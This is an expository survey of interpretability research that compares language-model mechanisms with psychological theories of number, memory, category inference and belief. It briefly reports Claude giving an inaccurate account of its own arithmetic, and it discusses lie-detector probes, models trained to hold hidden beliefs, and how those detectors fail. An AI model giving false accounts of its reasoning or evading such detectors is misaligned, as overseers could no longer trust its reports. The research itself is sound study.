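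The common-source explanation also applies. Cacioli found that the frequency of whole numbers in a large sample of web text falls with their size, roughly in proportion to n^−0.77. Logarithmic spacing represents quantities distributed like this efficiently when capacity is limited, and the same argument is a leading explanation of Weber's law in animals. Cacioli suggests that the statistics of text may be enough to produce the spacing, but didn't train models on altered text to check. If that is right, people and models may share the spacing because both encounter small numbers more often, even if they then use those numbers differently.

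### Digits, circles and a helix

A logarithmic number line would be poorly suited to addition, because adding the positions of two numbers gives the position of their product. For example, log 36 + log 59 = log(36 × 59), which is the position of 2,124. Researchers studying arithmetic in language models have found other number representations.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), by Levy and Geva, reports that language models represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. The digits 0 to 9 sit around each circle like the hours on a clock face, so 47 is at 4 on the tens circle and at 7 on the units circle. The numbers 47 and 57 therefore have the same position on the units circle, which we would not expect from a mental number line.

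Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, consider the causal evidence for that code limited. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also contained a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine terms:

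a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T gives a circle, and the position of the number a on it completes one turn every time a increases by T. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and this "generalised helix" has four circles that share one line.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in an approximation of the activation for the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct sum. In GPT-J, the largest effects at any layer were as follows.

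| What the researchers patched in | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine axes with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, which has 4,096 dimensions, and removing it did about as much damage as removing the entire activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal relevance, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit anything. The polynomial's nine terms can follow a logarithmic curve fairly closely over this range, but it recovered only 37% of the effect, so a smooth number line seems to leave out most of what GPT-J needs for addition.

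The helix does not capture everything about numbers. The nine axes with the most variation did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations.

### Adding with clocks

Circles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a circle of period 10, for example, each step is 36 degrees. In 36 + 59, the number 36 is at position 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at position 9, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. This is position 5, so the sum must end in 5.

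| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The circle of period 100 represents a number's last two digits, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so the same noise is less likely to change the last digit. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which fall at the same point on both circles.

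In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) copy the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum described the last token's activation better than the 27 axes with the most variation.

They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

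cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With the angles of period 10, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. The evidence that a model computes this identity is indirect. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama, which may combine this method with others.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the model's activations into components that each respond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these components influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, using components for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activate a component for a sum near 92. The other uses a component for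 adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to work out that the last digit is exactly 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Replacing components changed the output as this account predicts. The component for 6 + 9 is also active when the model completes certain academic citations, where it has to work out the year from the journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. As with the altered parse trees in BERT, such a specific change is good evidence that the model uses the component. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

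When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. None of the paths they traced uses this method. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

Someone who relied on Claude's account would have found that it closely matches how people add on paper. The common-source explanation predicts that match whatever the model does internally, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The traced paths do partly resemble human arithmetic, since many people also estimate sums and know the one-digit sums by heart. But the evidence for that similarity comes from the interventions, not from what the model said.

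### How both descriptions can be true

A model can have a logarithmic number line and still add with circles. Suppose an activation contains only three values for each number n: 10 × log₁₀ n, and the cosine and sine of n's position on a circle of period 10. Between 1 and 1,000, the logarithmic value varies by 30, while two numbers are never more than 2 apart on the circle. Distances measured over that range would therefore correctly show logarithmic spacing. But if a later layer computes the last digit of a sum from the cosine and sine, removing those two values would destroy that digit, and removing the logarithmic value would have no effect on it.

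The choice of stimuli can also hide one of the codes. Except for 15, every number above 9 in Cacioli's study ends in zero, so those numbers share a position on a units circle. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the logarithmic account and its close relatives fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run that analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark used every number from 0 to 99, which reveals the circles but covers a much narrower range of sizes.

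The tasks also require different precision. Deciding whether three dozen is more than 28 takes only a rough sense of size, while addition requires the exact last digit. Cacioli's interventions suggest that Llama's early layers use something like this rough sense of size. None of these studies applied both analyses to the same model doing the same task. A direct test would remove the logarithmic direction and the circles separately, then check whether removing the direction mainly harms comparison and removing the circles mainly harms addition.

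## Memory recall and category inference: psychological models tested by intervention

Weber's law predicts how well people can tell two quantities apart, but not the steps they use to compare them. Psychologists have proposed such steps for two other abilities, recalling a list of words and extending a fact about a category to its members. Researchers can therefore compare these steps with what a language model does, and intervene on the corresponding steps in the model.

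### Induction heads and free recall

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An induction head uses this process to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a model reads these words:

light, cat, table, water, light, cat

The order is random, so the words' meanings don't help predict the next word. At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "table", the word that followed "cat" the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict "table" again. Such heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

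*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares these heads with a standard model of free recall. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. Someone who has just recalled "cat" tends to continue with a word that was near it in the list, and more often with a later word than an earlier one. Psychologists describe each step by its lag, the number of positions it moves forward or backward in the list. If the list included "light, cat, table" in that order, the step from "cat" to "table" has a lag of +1 and the step from "cat" to "light" has a lag of −1.

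### The context maintenance and retrieval model

According to the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), people have a mental context that changes gradually as they study the list, and they link each word to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which brings back other words with similar contexts. The context changes according to

t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

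Here t_{i−1} is the previous context, t_i^IN is what the new word contributes, and β controls how fast the context changes. ρ keeps the length of the context at 1, so ρ = √(1 − β²) when every word is new.

Suppose β is 0.6, so ρ is 0.8, and each word on the list contributes only itself. A person studies "light, cat, table, water, stone". After "light", the context contains 0.6 of "light" and 0.8 of whatever was on the person's mind before the list. After "cat", it contains 0.6 of "cat", 0.48 of "light" and 0.64 of what was there before the list. When "table" appears, CMR links it to this context.

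When the person later recalls "table", the word itself and the old context linked to it can enter the current context. Either can cue another word, with a strength equal to its overlap with the context linked to that word. We calculate this overlap by multiplying the matching components and adding the results. For example, the context linked to "water" contains 0.6 of "table", so "table" itself cues "water" with a strength of 0.6.

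| Word | Lag from "table" | Cue from the word itself | Cue from its old context | 20% word, 80% old context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| cat | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| water | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| stone | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The word "table" cues only later words, because it was not yet part of the context when the earlier words appeared. The old context cues earlier and later words equally. The mixture therefore favours nearby words, especially later ones, as human recall does.

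### How an induction head resembles CMR

One known type of induction circuit uses two heads in succession. When "cat" appears a second time, the first head finds the earlier "cat" and copies its position. The second head uses that position to find the word that came next. CMR similarly uses a word to retrieve a context, then uses that context to retrieve another word.

The resemblance extends to the algebra. If f_k is the word just recalled, CMR retrieves its old context by computing

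Σ t_{l−1} (f_l · f_k)

where the sum runs over every studied word f_l and the context t_{l−1} that preceded it. Each context counts in proportion to how well its word matches the current one. An attention head does the same, except that it usually converts the matches into weights that add up to 1.

CMR builds up its context word by word, whereas a language model can process all the positions in a prompt at once. A second known type of induction circuit resembles CMR less. Its first head labels every token with the word before it, and its second head looks for the token labelled "cat". Both circuits attend to "table", so the attention pattern doesn't reveal which one a model uses. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

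### Could CMR have fitted anyway?

To compare real heads with CMR, Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 language models a random list of common words twice. For each head, they averaged the attention scores from words in the second copy to words in the first, at lags from −5 to +5. They then searched 4,620 combinations of three CMR parameters (β during study, β during recall, and the share of the old context), along with a scaling factor, for the curve closest to the head's. The "CMR distance" is the average squared error divided by the variance of the head's scores.

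Strong induction heads fitted well, with an average distance of 0.11 for the top 20. Their fitted β values were high but below 1, in a similar range to those estimated from human recall. These values rose early in training, as the models got better at predicting the repeated words. People who recall more words tend to have sharper curves too.

A good fit to CMR is weak evidence that a head does anything like human recall. CMR has four adjustable numbers with which to fit eleven scores, which gives it a lot of freedom. It can't fit everything, since many heads in GPT-2 had distances of around 2.4. If β is 1 and the old context plays no part, CMR recalls the list in perfect order, as an ideal induction head would. If only the old context matters, the strongest cue in the example is for "table" itself, with a value of 1. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current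 word, has the same pattern, and CMR also fitted one of these heads well.

Ji-An and colleagues addressed this worry by fitting a bell curve that also had four adjustable numbers. Its average distance was between 0.97 and 1.0, far worse than CMR's. This fit seems too poor for a fair comparison. If the variance in the formula is taken across lags, a flat line at the head's average score has a distance of about 1, so the bell curves did hardly better than flat lines. A narrow bell curve centred on lag +1 should fit a head with a single peak there much better, so the fitting procedure may have failed.

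The ablation has a similar weakness. Ji-An and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR reduced this advantage more than removing random heads did. But many of the best-fitting heads are induction heads, which researchers already knew to be important for in-context learning. As Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge, something about these heads other than their resemblance to human memory might explain the drop. Removing heads that fit CMR well but are not induction heads would be more informative.

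### Sharper than human recall

Later studies tested more specific features of human recall. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch and counted the heads whose attention peaked at lag +1. The smaller model has 144 heads, and they looked at 21 lags, so about 7 heads should peak at lag +1 by chance. They found 4 before training and 20 after, so the pattern depends on learning.

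However, these heads' attention faded gradually only at positive lags, and mostly within two to four tokens. People's preference for neighbouring items extends in both directions and over much longer periods.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured the next-word probabilities that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters output. They gave each model 500 words in random order, then repeated the word at the middle of the list, and averaged the probabilities over 5,000 shuffles. People are most likely to recall the word at lag +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2, which is also the order in the worked example. Most of the language models favoured lag +1 and showed almost no preference among the other neighbours. Llama's probabilities were nearly flat, and one version of Mistral mostly repeated the same word. Bajaj and colleagues call the sharp peak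 at lag +1 "a transformer-specific retrieval phenomenon".

The human order is a useful test because a random ranking of the four lags has only a 1 in 24 chance of matching it. A peak at lag +1 is much less informative, since any mechanism for copying sequences would produce it. Whether CMR predicts the human order depends on its parameters. If the mixture in the example were half and half, lag +2 would come before lag −1. CMR makes a strict prediction only if researchers estimate the parameters from people and apply them to the language model unchanged.

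The difference between the two sets of results may come partly from what the researchers measured. Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to attention scores, which the model then converts into weights. The conversion is exponential, so scores of 5 and 3 become weights in a ratio of about 7 to 1. A head with a gradual, human-looking curve of scores can therefore copy almost entirely from one word.

Both follow-ups found that induction heads matter for the peak. In GPT-2, removing these heads eliminated the peak, while removing the same number of other heads from the same layers usually had a much smaller effect. Results in the larger models were less consistent. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, removing 100 induction heads reduced the probability at lag +1 from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. In the base version of Gemma, removing induction heads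 reduced the probability from 7.1% to 0.2%, but removing random heads reduced it almost as much, to 0.5%.

Another way to test whether a model resembles human memory is to compare how the two fail. People with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe can still recall the end of a list, but their recall no longer moves between neighbouring words in the normal way. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) compares these patients with a network that has no attention mechanism.

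### Remembering when something happened

Psychologists also disagree about how people remember the order of events. People may store a signal of when each event happened, or work out the order from the story, for example by knowing that a murder has to come before its investigation. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested which explanation applies to two Llama models.

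Ninety-seven people who had recently read *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* saw pairs of 50-word passages and judged which came first. The Llama models answered the same question with the whole novel in their prompt. People and models were both more accurate when the passages were further apart. This match doesn't help choose between the theories, because both can explain it.

The researchers then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys most of the plot but still gives every passage a definite position. A model that relied on the plot should do much worse after the shuffle, while one that stored positions should be largely unaffected. Accuracy did not change significantly, which is good evidence against the plot explanation for these models. As in Henson's forward inference, the result is informative because the theories predict different outcomes.

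Pink and colleagues also looked for the stored positions. They fitted a direction for each attention head on a list of random nouns, then tested whether it tracked position in other texts, including a parliamentary transcript. One head in each model stood out. Removing its direction while the model read the two passages in the question lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance on average. In the smaller model, this was the only head whose removal significantly lowered accuracy, and amplifying its direction by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. A model with random weights showed little sign of the position code.

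This supports the use claim much better than the match in behaviour does, but it is less clear that the mechanism resembles human memory. The decisive experiment covers only the models, because nobody could reasonably ask people to read a shuffled novel. The models also have nearly perfect access to the text. Their position code is simpler than CMR's context, which consists largely of recent words. A direction that works for both random nouns and parliamentary debates seems to track position rather than content.

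### If birds are daxable, are robins?

If someone tells you that all birds are "daxable", you will probably conclude that robins are too. Psychologists call this property inheritance. The taxonomic account is that people store the fact that robins are birds and infer that whatever is true of birds is true of robins. The similarity account is that people judge how much robins resemble birds in general. In a 1998 study, Steven Sloman found that people extend such properties more readily to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. A purely taxonomic account does not predict this difference.

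Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested both accounts on four language models. They needed cases where the accounts make different predictions. For example, bees are closer to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82) on a similarity scale derived from human judgements. The similarity account therefore predicts that a model will extend a property of birds more readily to bees, while the taxonomic account predicts it will favour penguins because they are birds.

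The researchers built 4,032 pairs. Half contained a category and one of its members, and the rest contained a category and one of the most or least similar things outside it. They asked each model whether the second item is "daxable", a made-up property, given that the first is, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They repeated the analysis with a second similarity scale, based on how people use words in text.

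The models gave the taxonomically correct answer for 79–90% of the pairs. On average, they favoured "yes" for category members, typical or not. They usually favoured "no" for non-members, although Llama 3 leaned towards "yes" for those that were similar to the category on the scale derived from human judgements. Greater similarity made "yes" more likely among both members and non-members. Membership seems to have decided most answers, while similarity affected how strongly the models favoured them.

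The correlation between similarity and "yes" answers was 0.59–0.68 on the human scale and 0.26–0.42 on the text scale. These figures probably overstate the role of similarity, because members of a category also tend to be more similar to it than non-members are. The comparison within each group is better evidence.

### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that can swap directions as well as individual units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a two-unit network that computes "p and q". The network outputs "true" if the sum of its units is more than 1.8.

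| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| p true, q true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

If unit 1 represents p, copying its value from the second input to the first should make p true and change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The network does represent p and q separately, but its weights have rotated them by 20 degrees, so they aren't in separate units. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is exactly p. When we copy that coordinate from the second input to the first and then reapply the rotation, the sum is 0.08 and the answer becomes "true".

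In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. The researcher states a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, and the method learns a rotation that makes swaps change the output as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of new swaps that have the predicted effect. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

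A high alignment score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is right. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They found a perfect alignment with a variable for this relation, but further analysis showed that the model had stored only the identities of the two words and had not yet worked out the relation at that point in its computation.

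### Why neither account won

For property inheritance, the hypothesis was that the models combine whether A has the property with whether B is a kind of A. Given "birds" and "orchids", a model should answer "no". Swapping in the "kind of" value from a question about birds and robins should change the answer to "yes". The most effective swaps were near the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the largest Gemma model.

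A search this flexible might succeed even in a network with random weights, so Rodriguez and colleagues ran a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, replacing "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". The scores were always lower with these words, so the method had found something specific to the task.

They then tested the swaps on less similar members and more similar outsiders, the pairs on which the two accounts disagree. The table gives the results for the similarity scale derived from human judgements.

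| Model | Correct answers without swaps | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

If the swapped directions represented only membership, the conflicting pairs should be no harder than the others. If they represented only similarity, most swaps on the conflicting pairs should fail, because similarity points to the wrong answer. The results fall between these two predictions. On the text scale, the drop was much smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%.

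Rodriguez and colleagues' conclusion that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled slightly overstates the evidence. The swaps succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly on their own, and similarity explains many of the models' mistakes. We should therefore expect more failures on conflicting pairs even if membership and similarity have separate representations that both influence the answer. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by looking for one set of directions for membership and another for similarity, then testing whether they can change one without the other.

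The study still tells us more than a search for taxonomy alone would have, because the conflicting pairs reveal the role of similarity. Without them, a success rate of 80% or more would look like good evidence for the taxonomic account. The study also suggests an experiment on people, since Sloman never asked about things outside the category. If people work like these models, they should usually refuse to extend a property from birds to bats, but with less certainty than they would refuse to extend it to chairs.

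### Made-up categories

Another disadvantage of real words is that researchers can't control what a model has read about them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing eight things and their properties. They arranged the things in a tree, so that those on the same branch shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The text never mentioned the categories.

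The researchers also taught the models an extra property of one thing and tested whether it spread to others. The property spread to the thing's closest neighbour in the tree more than properties from other branches did. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. In a one-billion-parameter model, grouping the activations by similarity recovered the whole tree after this training but not before.

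The experiment shows that ordinary text prediction can produce human-like inferences about categories, as the common-source explanation suggests. It can't distinguish between the taxonomic and similarity explanations, because items in the same category also shared the most properties. Testing an invented item that belonged to a category but shared few of its properties, like a penguin among birds, would separate the two.

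Given the same amount of text, larger models generally learned individual facts faster but extended new properties less selectively within categories. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately and so have less need to group things together. A small model's match with human inference may therefore be weaker in a larger model trained on the same text.

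## Belief: consistency probes and false-belief tasks

Researchers have used theories of belief to look for what a language model itself treats as true and what it represents other people as believing. Answering "yes" when asked whether robins are daxable doesn't establish that a model holds anything to be true.

### Contrast-consistent search

A language model's answers don't reliably show what it has learned about the world. A model that imitates text will repeat common misconceptions, and one trained for high ratings may produce what its raters like to hear. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for a sign in the model's activations of whether a statement is true, without using the model's answers or any labels.

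Burns et al. (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that obeys a rule of probability theory: the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Many philosophers also treat this rule as a requirement of rational belief. Burns et al. expected few features other than truth to obey it.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text. A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, giving p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over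 all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero. Without the second term, a probe could make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
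| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes". Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 but reverses the answer. The loss therefore can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

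CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. This looked like evidence that the model had knowledge it did not express.

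### Why the rule does not identify truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of words, which has nothing to do with truth. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for even counts, and the reverse for odd ones. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The consistency term is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min(0, 1)² = 0. The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, for every question.

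A second theorem starts from any probe, however good or bad its loss. For any set of answers we choose, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. (The theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, on the altered ones. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed"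 with 100% accuracy.

Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly. A probe could do this without representing Alice's opinion as an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it would only need to detect whether the "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the word used for Alice's view. In a subtler version, Alice's dislike of capitalism led her to misclassify any text about a company. The final question didn't state her opinion, yet almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well.

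The random words and the stated opinion also distracted two simpler methods that ignore the rule, one of which uses only the axis of greatest variation. CCS agreed with that method far more often than two independent methods would. The consistency rule therefore seems to contribute little, and CCS seems to find mostly the most prominent difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once CCS has removed the one between "yes" and "no".

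That assumption often holds, or CCS would not have done so well on ordinary prompts. But almost any feature can obey the rule, so the likelihood ratio between "this direction represents truth" and "this direction represents something else" is close to 1, and obeying the rule is almost no evidence that a direction represents truth. CCS also trains its probe to obey the rule, so the probe's doing so can't count as a discovery about the model.

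### Negation

If the problem is the lack of labels, researchers could train a probe on statements labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried this on LLaMA 30b, using statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other topics. They tested the probes on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, and then on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of probes on three late layers.

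| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that tracked truth should have scored about 82% on the negated facts too. One that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would give the wrong answer whenever it was right about the original. The probes scored between these two figures, below chance. Further training that included the scientific facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements. One candidate is how often the words in a statement occur together.

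A different explanation is that truth takes up more than one direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two, one of which changes with negation. Suppose an activation has two numbers:

| Statement | Activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | (1, 2) | 3 |
| False, no negation | (−1, −2) | −3 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 1 |

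A probe trained only on statements without negation could add the two numbers, and would then be wrong about every negated statement. A probe trained on both kinds would learn to use only the first number. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this finding was right about 94% of simple statements and detected 95% of more realistic lies. A probe's failure on negated statements is therefore a good reason to reject that probe, but not to conclude that the model has no representation of truth.

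### Standards for calling something a belief

Negation is only one of many tests that a representation of truth might fail. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should have been able to learn.
- **Coherence:** it follows the rules of logic and probability, including the rule about negation.
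- **Uniformity:** the same representation works across subjects and kinds of statement.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

All four are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. Economists can offer somebody a dollar if a statement turns out to be true and see whether they take the bet, but a language model can't collect the dollar. (Others argue that behaviour should come first in attributing beliefs, even for language models.)

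Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that a system trained only to predict text can't believe anything. They argue that it confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured organisms that left more offspring, and some of those organisms came to track the truth because this helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

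Recent work suggests that uniformity is hard to satisfy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that linear truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and break down when it has to calculate and store intermediate results. They also depend heavily on the layer and on whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another, which explains why a probe trained on one task fails on another. The number of truth directions may also depend on what a model has learned. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, a single axis captured a smaller share of the available information about truth in models that could produce fewer of the facts.

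*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests for use by steering a model with directions that predict truth in only one domain and with a direction that predicts it in general. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, with an average gain of 0.05 on the study's measure. The general direction made it less truthful, by 0.07. So the direction that best satisfies uniformity does worst when used to control the model. Steering with it clearly has an effect, so the result doesn't prove that the direction is unused, but the effect isn't the one we would expect from a belief. No direction in these studies satisfies all four conditions well.

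### Whose belief?

Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to face an even harder problem because a probe might detect the beliefs of whichever character the model is simulating. A model that predicts text by many people can benefit from representing what they believe, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone else's.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this by having three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They collected 8,916 answers, checked them by hand and ran eight existing lie-detection probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. This comparison is the fairest one. If all the false answers came from conspiracy theorists and all the true ones from ordinary prompts, a probe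 could score well by recognising the conspiracy theorist.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On ordinary prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. On the specially trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, partly because, Cooney notes, the hidden beliefs had been selected for being visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

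### The false-belief task

Psychologists often test theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, with a task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. The experimenter then asks a child where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Maxi's belief has to be false, because if nobody had moved the chocolate, the child could answer correctly from their own knowledge without considering Maxi.

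*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting early results on language models. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written stories, which could not have been in its training text, and found that it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In a standard version, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that they believed the bag contained chocolate. Newer models do better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls their performance brittle under simple changes.

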